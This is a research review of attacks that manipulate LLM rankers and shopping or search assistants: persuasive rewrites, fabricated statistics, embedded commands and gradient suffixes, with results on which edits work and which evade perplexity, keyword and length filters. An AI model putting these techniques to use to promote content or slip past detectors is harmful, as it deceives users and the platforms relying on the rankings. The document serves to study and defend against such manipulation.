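Claims and commands both raise a page's rank. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) compared them under the same conditions. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, searched the web for answers to four questions, such as which hotels are best in a European capital. The researchers stored the pages and replayed them in the same order with only one page edited, so any change in the answer beyond the usual variation came from the edit.

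In each trial, an attacking LLM edited the page with one of 23 techniques, the target model answered, and a third model reported the page's rank back to the attacker. The attacker had 20 attempts. The techniques include ranking claims in the visible text, invented lists, claims in link titles or image descriptions, and instructions to the model, some encoded.

SIREN moved the target to first place in 62 of 124 trials, after 5.5 attempts on average. The unedited pages never reached first place in 160 replays. When each of the 62 successful edits was replayed in ten fresh sessions, the target kept first place in 80.5% of the sessions. The rate was 93.6% on Haiku and 58.3% on Sonnet.

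Claims raised rank far more than commands did. In visible text, with the same position and operation for both, claims reached first place in 10 of 12 trials and commands in 2 of 12. The mean NRG was 0.958 for claims and 0.208 for commands, though these values are partly inflated because they use the best rank from up to 20 attempts. On Sonnet, the newer model, commands had an NRG of only 0.042. Sonnet sometimes identified commands as embedded instructions and named the page they came from, but it did not consistently treat ranking claims, question-and-answer entries or lists as manipulation.

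In one trial, an attacker refined its claims over several attempts to promote a wildlife tour operator that Sonnet had left out of its top three. The attacker could change only link titles and image descriptions on the operator's own site. Its first edit called the operator the city's highest-rated, which got it an honourable mention. Several attempts later, the attacker began to imitate the review counts, ratings and platform badges that Sonnet cited in support of its favourites. It claimed 4.9 out of 5 from 1,057 reviews, "surpassing" a rival with 1,031. The operator rose to second place, and Sonnet's answer included the comment that it "markets itself as top-rated".

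The attacker then repeated the badge across many links, and the operator dropped out of the list again. When the attacker went back to the version that used the badge sparingly, the operator ranked first, and Sonnet's answer now included the made-up statistic as fact. The final text was more specific than the first, but no more forceful.

Texts also carried over from the harder model to the easier one. On the vegan pizza question, edits found against Sonnet worked on Haiku every time, while edits found against Haiku put the target first in only 17.5% of replays on Sonnet. The evidence covers eight combinations of question and model, all using one company's models, and the attacker was allowed to make false claims. Caville and colleagues did not test whether truthful claims would work as well.

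### Why persuasion works without a command

A platform wants its LLM ranker to place a hose higher when the listing gives good reasons to buy it, such as that it fits the buyer's engine or lasts longer than its rivals. The ranker usually can't check these claims, so a made-up reason affects the ranking in the same way as a true one. Unlike a garbled suffix, which pushes the model towards an answer that the listings don't support, persuasive text changes which answer they seem to support, so the model can be misled even when it follows its instructions perfectly.

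Persuasive text can also appeal to things other than the product itself, such as prestige or popularity. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs give weight to these cues in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* Their benchmark, BiasRecBench, has 200 cases each for choosing academic papers, products and job applicants, with about five options per case. One option is designed to be the best. In shopping, it meets every requirement in the query, while each of the others misses one. The team added a cue to one of the weaker options and measured how often each model still chose the best one, averaging three runs.

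| Cue added to a weaker option | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: very high sales | 86.5% → 62.5% | 86.0% → 66.5% | 89.5% → 71.0% |
| Product: invented "super brand" | 86.5% → 76.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 89.5% → 84.0% |
| Product: flash sale, few left | 86.5% → 84.0% | 86.0% → 68.0% | 89.5% → 90.0% |
| Paper: prestigious affiliation | 92.5% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 84.0% | 85.0% → 68.0% |
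| Paper: popular on GitHub | 92.5% → 67.0% | 94.0% → 86.0% | 85.0% → 69.0% |
| Paper: claims of a breakthrough | 92.5% → 92.5% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 85.0% → 89.0% |
| Applicant: praised by a chief executive | 64.5% → 44.0% | 82.0% → 73.5% | 80.0% → 74.5% |

Sales figures, affiliations and endorsements misled all three models, but grand language about a paper's own importance had almost no effect. Prestige and popularity also misled Gemini 3 Pro, the fourth large model in the study, although the reported figures for the size of the effect are inconsistent. Small differences mean little because accuracy varied widely between experiments even before the team added any cue. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the unedited hiring cases ranged from 56.5% to 91.0%.

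Training a model to reason at length helped it resist commands more than claims of popularity. Tang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with a reasoning model of the same size. When a weaker product came with a command to choose it, Qwen picked the best product in 8.5% of cases, while the reasoning model did so in 45.0%. When the weaker product claimed high sales instead, both models picked the best product in 66.5% of cases.

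The cues worked only when the options were closely matched. When the best applicant met all three hiring criteria and the others met two, praise from an authority raised the rate at which GPT-4o chose a weaker applicant from 13.0% to 26.5%. When the others met only one criterion, the same praise had almost no effect, and GPT-4o's accuracy stayed near 99%. Real shortlists often contain several products that would suit the buyer, so a sentence about sales can decide their order.

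It is debatable whether all of this counts as bias. The study treats each cue as irrelevant to quality, but one of its hiring edits gives the applicant a degree from MIT and a leading job at Google, which an employer would reasonably consider if they were true. High sales can also be evidence that a product works. The shopping results are harder to justify, because the models chose a popular product that missed at least one stated requirement over a product that met them all.

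Earlier evidence pointed the other way. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on real web pages with conflicting answers to contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

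The two studies differ in their tasks and models, and no experiment has separated these explanations. Their findings may conflict less than they seem to. A neutral tone and most of what the breakthrough rewrites added are matters of style, while a sales figure or an endorsement is a claim that bears on the choice. If models respond mainly to claims, an authority rewrite that changes only the tone should move a page less than one that adds a new fact. A writer can also supply the relevance that Wan and colleagues found to matter most, and IDEM's connecting sentences are written to do that.

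## Which kinds of manipulation move rankings most?

Research groups have mostly tested edits on their own product lists, with their own prompts and rankers, so readers can't compare the published gain for a garbled suffix with the one for a persuasive review. Nimase and colleagues compared 15 methods in a single test.

### Fifteen methods under one protocol

The team arranged five existing datasets, most of them product catalogues, into 83 lists of seven to ten items. Each item served once as the target, for a total of 729 targets. The prompt for each LLM ranker was "I am looking for a" followed by a category such as "blender", with an instruction to rank all the items. The main ranker was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. The team then scored the same texts on Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini, and on one cross-encoder, bge-reranker-v2-m3. Because one dataset supplies 399 of the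 729 targets, the team weighted each dataset equally in the averages.

The three gradient methods (STS, RAF and StealthRank) computed their suffixes using Llama's weights. In the simplest black-box method, Llama wrote one short persuasive suffix without feedback. Tree search also used Llama to write suffixes. It began with three, kept the best five at every level and tried three new versions of each, for up to five levels.

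GPT-4o mini produced each of the ten fixed-style rewrites in a single pass. Eight of the styles come from Aggarwal and colleagues, and the other two from *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025). One of those two applies the individual styles together, and the other puts a summary written for a language model in front of the page.

| Method | What the writer learns from the ranker | Mean NRG | Targets moved to first place |
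|---|---|---|---|
| STS suffix | gradients | 0.013 | 0% |
| RAF suffix | gradients | 0.026 | 6% |
| StealthRank suffix | gradients | 0.031 | 10% |
| One persuasive suffix | nothing | 0.053 | 7% |
| Summary for LLMs | nothing | 0.079 | 15% |
| Authority rewriting | nothing | 0.083 | 9% |
| Added statistics | nothing | 0.090 | 10% |
| Added citations | nothing | 0.098 | 12% |
| Added quotations | nothing | 0.105 | 15% |
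| Combined rewriting | nothing | 0.125 | 22% |
| Tree search | ranks | 0.179 | 24% |

These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B. Tree search achieved a little over a third of the possible average of about 0.5. The remaining four styles (smoother prose, simpler language, technical terms and unusual words) gained at most 0.02. The STS row covers only 30 targets because the method's released code produced valid suffixes for just one dataset.

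Tree search's lead over combined rewriting is uncertain. The difference of 0.054 is not statistically significant after correction for the 276 pairs of methods compared, and the two tie on GPT-4o mini. Tree search also needed an average of 74 rankings per target, while combined rewriting needed one call to a writing model and none to the ranker. A seller with no access to the ranker could therefore get most of the effect for very little money.

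The figure for authority may be a little low, because the team left out the original instruction's request for guarantee-style claims. The rewrites still added claims as well as changing the tone. One called a blender "the ultimate choice" for demanding families, which its original description did not say.

### Why more access did not give a stronger attack

RAF and StealthRank, the attacks that had access to the ranker's weights, gained the least. Five of the six rewrites in the table beat both by a statistically significant margin, although the rewriting model had no access to the ranker.

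This result depends on the prompt each attack used. The gradient methods searched with the prompts in their own released code, while tree search queried the ranker with the same prompt used for the final scores. The comparison therefore does not show that gradient methods are weak in general. Nimase and colleagues did not run a gradient search on the deployed prompt, which would have tested this directly.

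Results also depend on the choice of data. RAF gained 0.18 on the largest dataset, about as much as the strong rewrites, but had negative gains on two others. If every target counts equally, its average rises from 0.026 to 0.097, above the single persuasive suffix and the summary for LLMs but still below the other rewrites and tree search.

Tree search and the single suffix used the same writing model, and Nimase and colleagues attribute the 0.125 gap between them to feedback. But the prompts also differ. The tree search prompt includes the names of competing products, allows up to 60 words, and encourages comparisons, social proof and guarantees. The single-suffix prompt includes only the target's name and description and limits the text to fewer than 50 tokens. Some of the gap may come from the fuller prompt.

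Single suffixes written by stronger models, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o mini, gained 0.051 and 0.042, no more than Llama's. The suffixes that the search found on Llama also worked on other rankers, with gains of 0.160 on Qwen2.5-14B, 0.187 on Mistral-7B and 0.096 on GPT-4o mini. The gradient suffixes, computed on the same Llama model, gained at most 0.034 on any LLM ranker.

### How the evaluation script changes a gain

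StealthRank's mean gain fell from 0.25 under its own script to 0.05 under the shared protocol, but the size of the drop varied widely by dataset. The gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03 on the product catalogues released with STS, from 0.43 to 0.16 on the largest dataset, and from 0.05 to 0.04 on a set of shortened product descriptions.

One difference between the scripts is the chat template, the fixed markers that show a model where the instructions end and the user's message begins. StealthRank's released code wraps Llama-3.1 in the template of the older Llama-2, both when it searches for a suffix and when it scores the result. A suffix can therefore depend on markers that no proper deployment would use, although it is unknown how much of the drop this explains. Even when the search was repeated with the correct template, the method gained only 0.031 under the shared protocol.

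A published gain therefore depends on both the method and the script. The two StealthRank scores differ by a factor of five, while authority rewriting and tree search differ by a factor of about two, so a ranking assembled from different papers could put the methods in almost any order. Nimase and colleagues made this comparison only for StealthRank, and gradient-optimised text is probably the most fragile kind.

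CORE, which appends reasoning or invented reviews, gives a rough idea of how well fluent text works. Jin and colleagues reported that their best strategy moved the target into the top three in 86.6% of cases. Yu and colleagues ran the same optimisation loop with GPT-4o mini in every role, on queries that covered web pages as well as products. Reviews moved the target into the top three in 66.7% of cases and reasoning texts in 47.0%, a substantial fall but much smaller than StealthRank's.

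Even with a fixed script, gains differ widely between datasets. Tree search gained 0.32 on the largest dataset and 0.05 on the STS catalogues, where no method exceeded 0.063. The order of the methods varies less than the size of their gains, particularly between LLM rankers. Agreement on that order between any two of the four LLM rankers was 0.84 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 an unrelated one.

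### Studies in which rewriting barely worked

Two other studies found that a single rewrite has almost no effect on rankings. Yu and colleagues applied Aggarwal and colleagues' nine styles to the target listing of 480 Amazon queries. The rewritten targets reached the top three in 7 to 9% of lists, compared with 7.1% for the unedited ones. A rewrite improved the target's rank in 11 to 16% of lists, but some of the apparent successes were offset by other targets falling. Authority rewriting brought 12 targets into the top three, but the total there rose only from about 34 to 37, so about nine others must have dropped out.

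Puerto and colleagues tested styles of rewriting on more than 1,900 queries in six domains: retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. They measured how many places earlier an answer cited the rewritten document. They found a significant improvement in only three of 54 combinations of style and domain, all in shopping. Combined rewriting helped retail products, and the summary for LLMs helped both retail products and video games. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, no style helped, and every style moved retail products down by an average of 0.3 to 0.8 places.

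Authority rewriting moved Puerto and colleagues' retail products up by 0.11 places when GPT-4o mini was the ranker. In a list of ten, that is an NRG of 0.11/9, or about 0.012, well below the 0.083 that Nimase and colleagues measured on Llama.

The choice of ranker accounts for about half of this gap. Nimase and colleagues measured an NRG of only 0.048 for authority rewriting on GPT-4o mini, the hardest of their four LLM rankers to move. Chance does not explain the rest of the gap, because 0.048 corresponds to 0.43 places, and the uncertainty in Puerto and colleagues' result, with 500 retail queries, is roughly 0.1 places either way.

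The measures explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Puerto and colleagues asked the model to recommend its best five products out of ten, so a climb from ninth to seventh does not show in the answer. Yu and colleagues' top-three figure also misses small climbs, but this matters less because at least 84% of the rewrites did not improve the target's rank.

The baseline matters more in Yu and colleagues' test. Their target product was always last in a list that kept Amazon's order, and without an edit it reached the top three in 7.1% of lists, compared with 30% expected by chance. A rewrite had to overcome both the order and the listing's weaker match to the query. The ranker also received prices, ratings and review counts, which rewriting a description doesn't change. Nimase and colleagues, by contrast, shuffled their lists and supplied only names and descriptions.

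The largest remaining difference is probably the query. Puerto and colleagues used real Amazon searches for their retail products, and such searches rule out some candidates. Nimase and colleagues drew ten items at random from each domain of that benchmark and replaced the searches with requests like "I am looking for a product". Any item satisfies such a request, so the candidates differ in little except their writing. On these items, combined rewriting gained 0.18 on Llama, while Puerto and colleagues' retail result for the same style converts to 0.02. This fits the BiasRecBench finding that a persuasive cue changes a model's choice only when the options are closely matched. Nobody has yet tested the same rewrites under both vague and specific queries.

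The studies agree that smoother prose and simpler language had almost no effect, and that feedback from the ranker helped greatly, even in the set-up where single rewrites failed. With the same ranker and the target again last in the list, Yu and colleagues' optimised reviews raised the share of targets in the top three from 16.5% to 66.7% across their products and web pages.

Puerto and colleagues also found that moving an unedited retail product to the front of the model's prompt raised it 2.77 places in the answer, nearly eight times as much as the best rewrite. The retriever usually sets the order of the prompt, so conventional search optimisation still matters a great deal. The average gain from rewriting shrank towards zero as the share of sellers using the same style rose from one in ten to all of them, since one item can only rise if another falls.

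### Where cross-encoders disagree

Cross-encoders respond to different edits than LLM rankers do. Agreement between their ordering of the methods and those of the four LLM rankers was only 0.17 to 0.59, compared with 0.84 or more among the LLM rankers.

| Method | NRG on the four LLM rankers | NRG on the cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 0.071 to 0.177 | −0.103 |
| Added statistics | 0.048 to 0.149 | −0.029 |
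| Added citations | 0.070 to 0.172 | 0.004 |
| Authority rewriting | 0.048 to 0.096 | 0.051 |
| StealthRank suffix | 0.005 to 0.034 | 0.115 |
| Combined rewriting | 0.082 to 0.279 | 0.122 |
| Tree search | 0.096 to 0.187 | 0.129 |
| One persuasive suffix | 0.053 to 0.064 | 0.135 |
| Summary for LLMs | 0.079 to 0.146 | 0.288 |

A cross-encoder scores how well a page matches the query, and the summary for LLMs begins by restating what kind of product the page describes. StealthRank's suffixes may help similarly because they tend to repeat product words such as "blender". An invented expert quotation doesn't improve the match and dilutes the words that do, but it gives an LLM ranker a reason to prefer the product.

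The disagreement between the two kinds of ranker does not protect a platform from every fluent edit. Bigdeli and colleagues' connecting sentences work on both, probably because both reward a match with the query. The two kinds disagree mainly on edits that add credibility without adding relevance.

### Which attacks survive retrieval and reranking

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went beyond these tests by running seven attacks through a pipeline that could drop the edited product before the final answer. Either BM25 or a dense retriever picked ten products from an Amazon search collection. Qwen3-8B, an open model, reranked them, then recommended three of the top five.

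The team ran each attack in two ways. In the first, the edited product was always among the ten. In the second, the team put the edited text back into the collection and reran the search, so the edit could push the product out of the ten. The table gives the results for products that originally ranked tenth, averaged over the two retrievers.

| Attack | Still retrieved | Recommended, place guaranteed | Recommended, full pipeline |
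|---|---|---|---|
| CORE reasoning | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| CORE review | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| Tree search | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Command to the model | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| RAF suffix | 77% | 2% | 2% |
| StealthRank suffix | 77% | 2% | 1% |
| STS suffix | 71% | 1% | 1% |

The search step hurt the command most, because the command's fixed text is unrelated to the shopper's query and weakens the match the retriever measures. CORE's reasoning texts repeat the query several times, and retrieval helped them. Products promoted with tree search usually got through retrieval, but in the full pipeline the reranker often placed them sixth or lower, below the cutoff.

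Yin and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks largely fail before they reach the final model. Retrieval is not the main reason, because the suffixes failed almost as completely when their product was guaranteed to reach the reranker, which put only 3.5 to 8% of them in its top five. Most conditions favoured the attacks, since the team computed the suffixes on the weights of the same Qwen model and adapted the final prompt from the papers that introduced the methods. But the reranker's prompt came from a different method, so the result supports Nimase and colleagues' finding that suffixes work poorly under a prompt they were not built for.

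Reranking raised the attacks' average success because it moved edited products towards the top of the list before the final model read it and wrote the answer. The reranker favoured edited products that came late in its input, while the final model favoured early ones, so testing only one step can make an edit look stronger or weaker than it is. The experiment used one small model and one shopping collection, and the products had only titles and bullet points, without ratings or sales figures that might have counted against a false claim.

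### Tests on models released in 2026

Most of these measurements come from models released in 2024 or 2025, and few tests cover newer ones. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven rewriting methods on five current models. A small reranker chose five of ten pages for each question, and the model answered from those five. Without any defence, the answers used the rewritten page as a source in 45% of cases on GPT-5.5, 49% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 51% on GLM-5.2, and 53% on both Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 Code.

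These rates show that current models readily use rewritten pages, but not how much the rewriting helped. Five of ten pages were chosen, so a page picked at random would have had a 50% chance of reaching the model. All five models relied on the same reranker, which may be why their rates are so similar.

Caville and colleagues' SIREN experiment, which included Claude Sonnet 5, gives firmer evidence of an effect because it compared edited pages with unedited ones.

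*VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) compares 11 ways of rewriting a web page about the 2024 US presidential election or the 2026 Japanese lower-house election. It measures how much more the answer mentions a chosen candidate or party, whether favourably or not. Reorganising the page, or arguing for a position by contrasting it with alternatives and answering objections, increased mentions more than adding quotations and statistics or changing the wording. Rewrites that did not specify whom to promote rarely helped any particular candidate or party, since 92% of the American pages mentioned both major parties.

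Rewriting a single page also had less effect than some details of the user's profile. When the researchers told a model which party the voter belonged to, mentions of the candidates shifted by up to 11.6 percentage points.

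## Do filters built for adversarial text also catch fluent manipulation?

Filters built to catch garbled suffixes miss nearly all of the fluent edits that raise ranks most. In one test, a perplexity filter flagged honest pages more often than manipulated ones. Some cruder checks work better against particular edits. A list of promotional words removes most of the gain from combined rewriting, and a length limit catches most CORE texts, but a writer can change both word choice and length.

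### How a perplexity filter works

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number:

PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁))

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and −log *p* is a token's surprise, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of 3 nats, and one with a probability of 0.03% has 8 nats. A perplexity of 20 means that the average surprise per token is the same as if each token came from 20 equally likely options.

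The simplest filter flags a text if its overall perplexity exceeds a threshold, but a short suffix may not raise the perplexity of a long page enough to be flagged. Suppose a product page has 300 tokens with an average surprise of 3 nats, and the seller appends a garbled suffix of 20 tokens that average 8 nats. The average for the whole page rises to (300 × 3 + 20 × 8) / 320 = 3.3 nats. This raises the page's perplexity from 20 to about 27, which is also the perplexity of many legitimate pages.

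A windowed filter avoids this dilution by splitting the text into short windows, often ten tokens long, and giving the page the score of its worst window. The clean windows in the example still score about 20, while a window inside the suffix scores about 3,000. But a single odd window can now get an honest page flagged, and a long page is more likely to contain one.

Two studies from 2023 tried perplexity filters on jailbreak prompts. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that perplexity alone also flagged ordinary prompts. A small decision tree using perplexity and text length resolved these false positives and still caught most attacks.

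*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of filter on suffixes made with GCG. Each threshold was set at the highest score among harmful requests without suffixes. The filters missed at most 1% of the attacks on each of five models. Averaged over the models, the whole-text filter also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The thresholds were probably too strict for more varied text because the requests used to set them were all of one kind.

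Jain and colleagues also tried to beat their own filters by adding a perplexity term to the GCG loss. With a small weight on this term, the strings almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the strings stopped working as jailbreaks. The researchers concluded that the optimisers of the time could not produce strings that had low perplexity and still worked as attacks. The later methods StealthRank and RAF get much closer.

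### What perplexity catches in ranking attacks

Nimase and colleagues used Vicuna-7B to score the perplexity of each edited description and divided it by the original's perplexity, scored with the same model. The table gives the average ratio over their five datasets and the ratio on the dataset that mixes products with books, news, debates and web pages. The STS figure comes from a single product dataset.

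| Edit | All datasets | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| STS suffix | 8.97 (one dataset) | no valid suffixes |
| StealthRank suffix | 4.32 | 3.00 |
| RAF suffix | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| Unusual words | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Authority rewriting | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| Smoother prose | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Tree search | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Added quotations | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Combined rewriting | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Summary for LLMs | 0.36 | 0.56 |

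The three gradient methods raise perplexity, but every kind of edit that gained much in rank lowers it on average. A filter that flags high perplexity is therefore less likely to flag text from tree search and the strong rewrites than the original text they replaced.

The ratios overstate how easy the gradient suffixes are to catch, because a platform usually has no original page for comparison. It has to compare each page with other sellers' pages, and unmanipulated pages can easily differ in perplexity by more than RAF's factor of 1.56. On the dataset where RAF worked best, with a gain of 0.18, its ratio was only 1.28.

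Yu and colleagues tested a windowed filter on 1,776 suffixes released by StealthRank's developers. The filter flags text if any ten-token window has a perplexity above 20,000, a threshold Yu and colleagues had set beforehand using Amazon listings and web passages. The limit probably has to be this high because honest listings contain part numbers and model codes. The garbled suffix in the worked example, at about 3,000, would pass.

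At this threshold the filter caught 22% of the StealthRank suffixes and flagged 0.2% of 429 honest descriptions from the same product data. The AUROC was 0.92, so the filter's score separated the two groups much better than the recall suggests. Yu and colleagues then chose a new threshold on the StealthRank data, which a platform could not do without knowing which texts were manipulated. Even then, at an FPR of 1%, recall was only about 44% overall, ranging from 23% to 63% depending on the model that the suffixes were optimised on.

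Results are similar for attacks on retrievers. *Someone Hid It* (2026) tested edited documents in collections of about 50,000 each. The edits raised every document's perplexity, but most of the edited documents stayed out of the 100 highest perplexity scores in their collection, and none exceeded the maximum. This is a demanding test for a filter, because flagging only 100 of 50,000 documents means an FPR of 0.2%. A looser threshold would catch more edited documents but also flag many more legitimate ones.

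These filters rarely catch fluent text. Yu and colleagues set a windowed filter's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 2.8% of CORE's reasoning texts and 5.4% of its reviews, while flagging 1.3% of honest texts. The AUROC was 0.66. The filter read only the first 1,024 tokens, and 457 of the 1,152 attacked texts reached that limit. Truncation cannot explain the result, because the filter also missed at least 93% of the shorter texts.

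The same group had GPT-4o mini write six other kinds of promotional text, including invented certifications, made-up sales figures and lists of every possible use. They appended each kind to 120 listings. Their detector's perplexity gate, set at a limit of 20,000, caught none of the 720 altered listings. Even blocks of repeated search terms passed, perhaps because repetition makes words more predictable.

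Li and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on rewritten web pages that kept the original facts. They set the limit at 45.6, the 99th percentile of perplexity for 120 honest pages, and moved any page above it behind the others before choosing five of ten for the model to read. The attack success rate, the share of answers that cited the rewritten page, averaged 50.3% across five models without the filter and 50.0% with it.

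The filter flagged 15 of 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and 252 of 5,544 honest ones (4.5%), so it was nearly twice as likely to flag an honest page as a rewritten one. It pushed eight rewritten pages out of the top five, but four others moved in when honest pages above them fell. The 4.5% false positive rate was also well above the intended 1%. With only 120 calibration pages, one or two unusual ones determine where the 99th percentile lies.

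Perplexity filtering failed in the same way against planted false passages. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), attackers add passages to a collection so that a question-answering system gives an answer they chose. GPT-4 wrote part of each passage, and the filter could catch most of them only by also flagging a large share of clean texts.

### Why not flag text that is too smooth?

LLM rewrites are often more predictable than human writing, so a platform could add a lower limit on perplexity and flag pages that fall below it. Combining rewriting with summaries for LLMs cut perplexity by more than half, so this approach looks promising.

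Smoothness, however, does not explain the gains in rank. Smoother prose and authority rewriting have the same average ratio, 0.86, but smoother prose gained about 0.01 in normalised rank and authority rewriting gained 0.083. A lower limit would treat a seller who asked an LLM to fix clumsy sentences the same as one who asked it to call a blender "the ultimate choice". Many honest sellers now use LLMs to write or edit their listings.

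A lower limit on perplexity would also miss much of the manipulation. On the mixed dataset, authority rewriting, added quotations and tree search all raised perplexity slightly. The original texts may have been smoother, so whether a rewrite looks too smooth depends on the text it replaced, which the platform can't see. A seller who learned of the limit could add a few rarer words to raise perplexity, which the unusual-words style did by 24% on average.

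Li and colleagues describe their filter as removing pages outside a benign range, but it had only an upper limit. Their result therefore does not measure how well a lower limit would work.

### Looking for a change partway through a text

A fluent suffix may contain no unusual window of text but still differ from the text before it. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) looks for the point where the text changes by measuring the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a quantity RAF also uses. Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are before the next token appears, whereas perplexity depends on how improbable the actual token was.

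The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before the user's text. Take the median entropy *μ* and a measure of spread *σ*, which is 1.48 times the median distance from *μ*.
2. Convert the entropy *H*ₜ at each token of the user's text to *Z*ₜ = (*H*ₜ − *μ*) / *σ*.
3. Keep a running total that never falls below zero: *W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ − *k*). The constant *k* is 0 in the main experiments.
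4. Raise an alarm when *W*ₜ reaches a threshold. The last point at which the total was zero marks the likely start of the suffix.

In ordinary text, *Z* goes up and down, and its running total, called a CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps returning to zero. If *Z* averages 0.5 over a 30-token suffix, the total climbs to about 15, even though no single token stands out. To catch the same suffix, a windowed filter would have to flag short stretches that average 0.5, which ordinary text often reaches by chance.

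Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 jailbreak prompts from five attack methods, most of them designed to be fluent, and 1,012 harmless questions. Because they chose questions with about the same perplexities as the fluent attacks, whole-text perplexity was bound to fail, and its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on all six models tested.

They scored the detectors mainly by F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. Since half the prompts were attacks, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67. The entropy detector scored between 0.77 and 0.85, and the best windowed perplexity filter between 0.74 and 0.83. The gap was widest on Llama-2-7B, where the entropy detector had an F1 of 0.82 against the filter's 0.74, and an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.77. On Vicuna-7B the two tied on F1, and the windowed filter had the higher AUROC.

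Most of the improvement came from the running total, not entropy. When the researchers applied the same procedure to token surprise, from which perplexity is computed, F1 on Llama-2-7B rose to 0.87 and AUROC to 0.92. They kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. A platform that already computes perplexity could try the running total with almost no extra computation.

The detector has a high false-positive rate, which the F1 score doesn't show. On Llama-2-7B, about a fifth of the prompts it flagged were harmless, which implies that it flagged roughly one in five harmless questions. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rate might be lower on ordinary traffic.

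The entropy detector also lost its advantage on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers left one attack method out while setting the threshold and then tested on it, the detector's average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, slightly below the 0.47 to 0.51 of the best windowed filters. The general drop in F1 is partly due to the test sets, which contained far fewer attacks than harmless prompts.

All of these tests used jailbreak suffixes that followed a harmful request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave retrieved text, such as web pages, to future work, so the detector's value against ranking manipulation is unknown. It might work on RAF, which puts more weight on its ranking loss where entropy is high and many words would fit, but it may miss a review drafted by an LLM, which needs no such positions. Honest listings may also cause false alarms when they switch from a description to a table of specifications.

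### Word lists and phrase patterns

A keyword filter flags any text containing a word or phrase from a fixed list. Nimase and colleagues used a list of 24 words, such as "best", "superior" and "ultimate", and 54 phrases, such as "top choice" and "rank first". The filter flagged about 6% of original descriptions. The table shows how many edited texts it flagged and the residual gain, which is the average gain left after undoing the flagged edits.

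| Edit | Flagged | NRG before | Residual NRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rewriting | 74% | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| Tree search | 44% | 0.179 | 0.098 |
| Added citations | 42% | 0.098 | 0.053 |
| Added quotations | 40% | 0.105 | 0.042 |
| Summary for LLMs | 39% | 0.079 | 0.048 |
| One persuasive suffix | 37% | 0.053 | 0.033 |
| Authority rewriting | 31% | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| Added statistics | 19% | 0.090 | 0.071 |

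The filter removed 88% of the gain from combined rewriting, the strongest rewrite. Combined rewriting applies every style at once, which gives promotional words more chances to appear. Statistics can be added without promotional words, and the filter left most of the gain from them in place.

The result for combined rewriting may not hold once sellers know about the list. GPT-4o mini wrote these texts without being told to avoid promotional words, and a seller could add that instruction. The tree search prompt did tell its model to avoid six such words, including "best" and "top", but 44% of the suffixes still contained something from the full list of 78 entries. For example, one included the phrase "the ultimate fusion of power and precision". Nimase and colleagues did not test a writer who knew the whole list, so it is unknown how much a writer would lose by avoiding it.

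Words like "first", "leading" and "must" are also common in honest writing. The filter flagged at most 4% of originals in each of the four product datasets, but 20% in the mixed one. The 20% figure comes from only 60 texts, but it is consistent with the word list, since news and debate pages use these words without selling anything.

Phrase patterns have a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues tested the 20 patterns that CORE's developers had published as a possible defence, flagging any text that matched at least one. The patterns caught 88.9% of reasoning texts, which use step-by-step wording, but only 34.4% of reviews, and they flagged 19.6% of honest texts. Yu and colleagues' own rules, which required at least two matches, caught 79.2% of reasoning texts and 70.5% of reviews, and flagged 14.2% of honest texts. Both lists include ordinary words in product descriptions, such as "then" and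 "step" in the first and "best" and "unlike" in the second.

Another check by Yu and colleagues looks for inflated relevance. It measures how densely a listing packs in query words, numbers and suggested uses, how close it is to the query compared with rival listings, and whether its superlatives contradict its star rating. The check caught 20 of the 120 listings with blocks of repeated search terms, the kind of appended text that improved a target's rank most often. It caught none of the 600 listings with the other five kinds of text. One of those kinds, a list of every conceivable user and situation, was what the check was designed to catch, but its threshold was too cautious.

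### Length limits

The best simple filter that Yu and colleagues tested only counted characters. Honest texts had a median length of 1,240 characters, and texts with a CORE addition had a median of 4,444. A limit of 3,437 characters caught 87.2% of reasoning texts and 80.2% of reviews at an FPR of 1.1%. The filter's AUROC was 0.988, about the same as the team's LLM-based detector.

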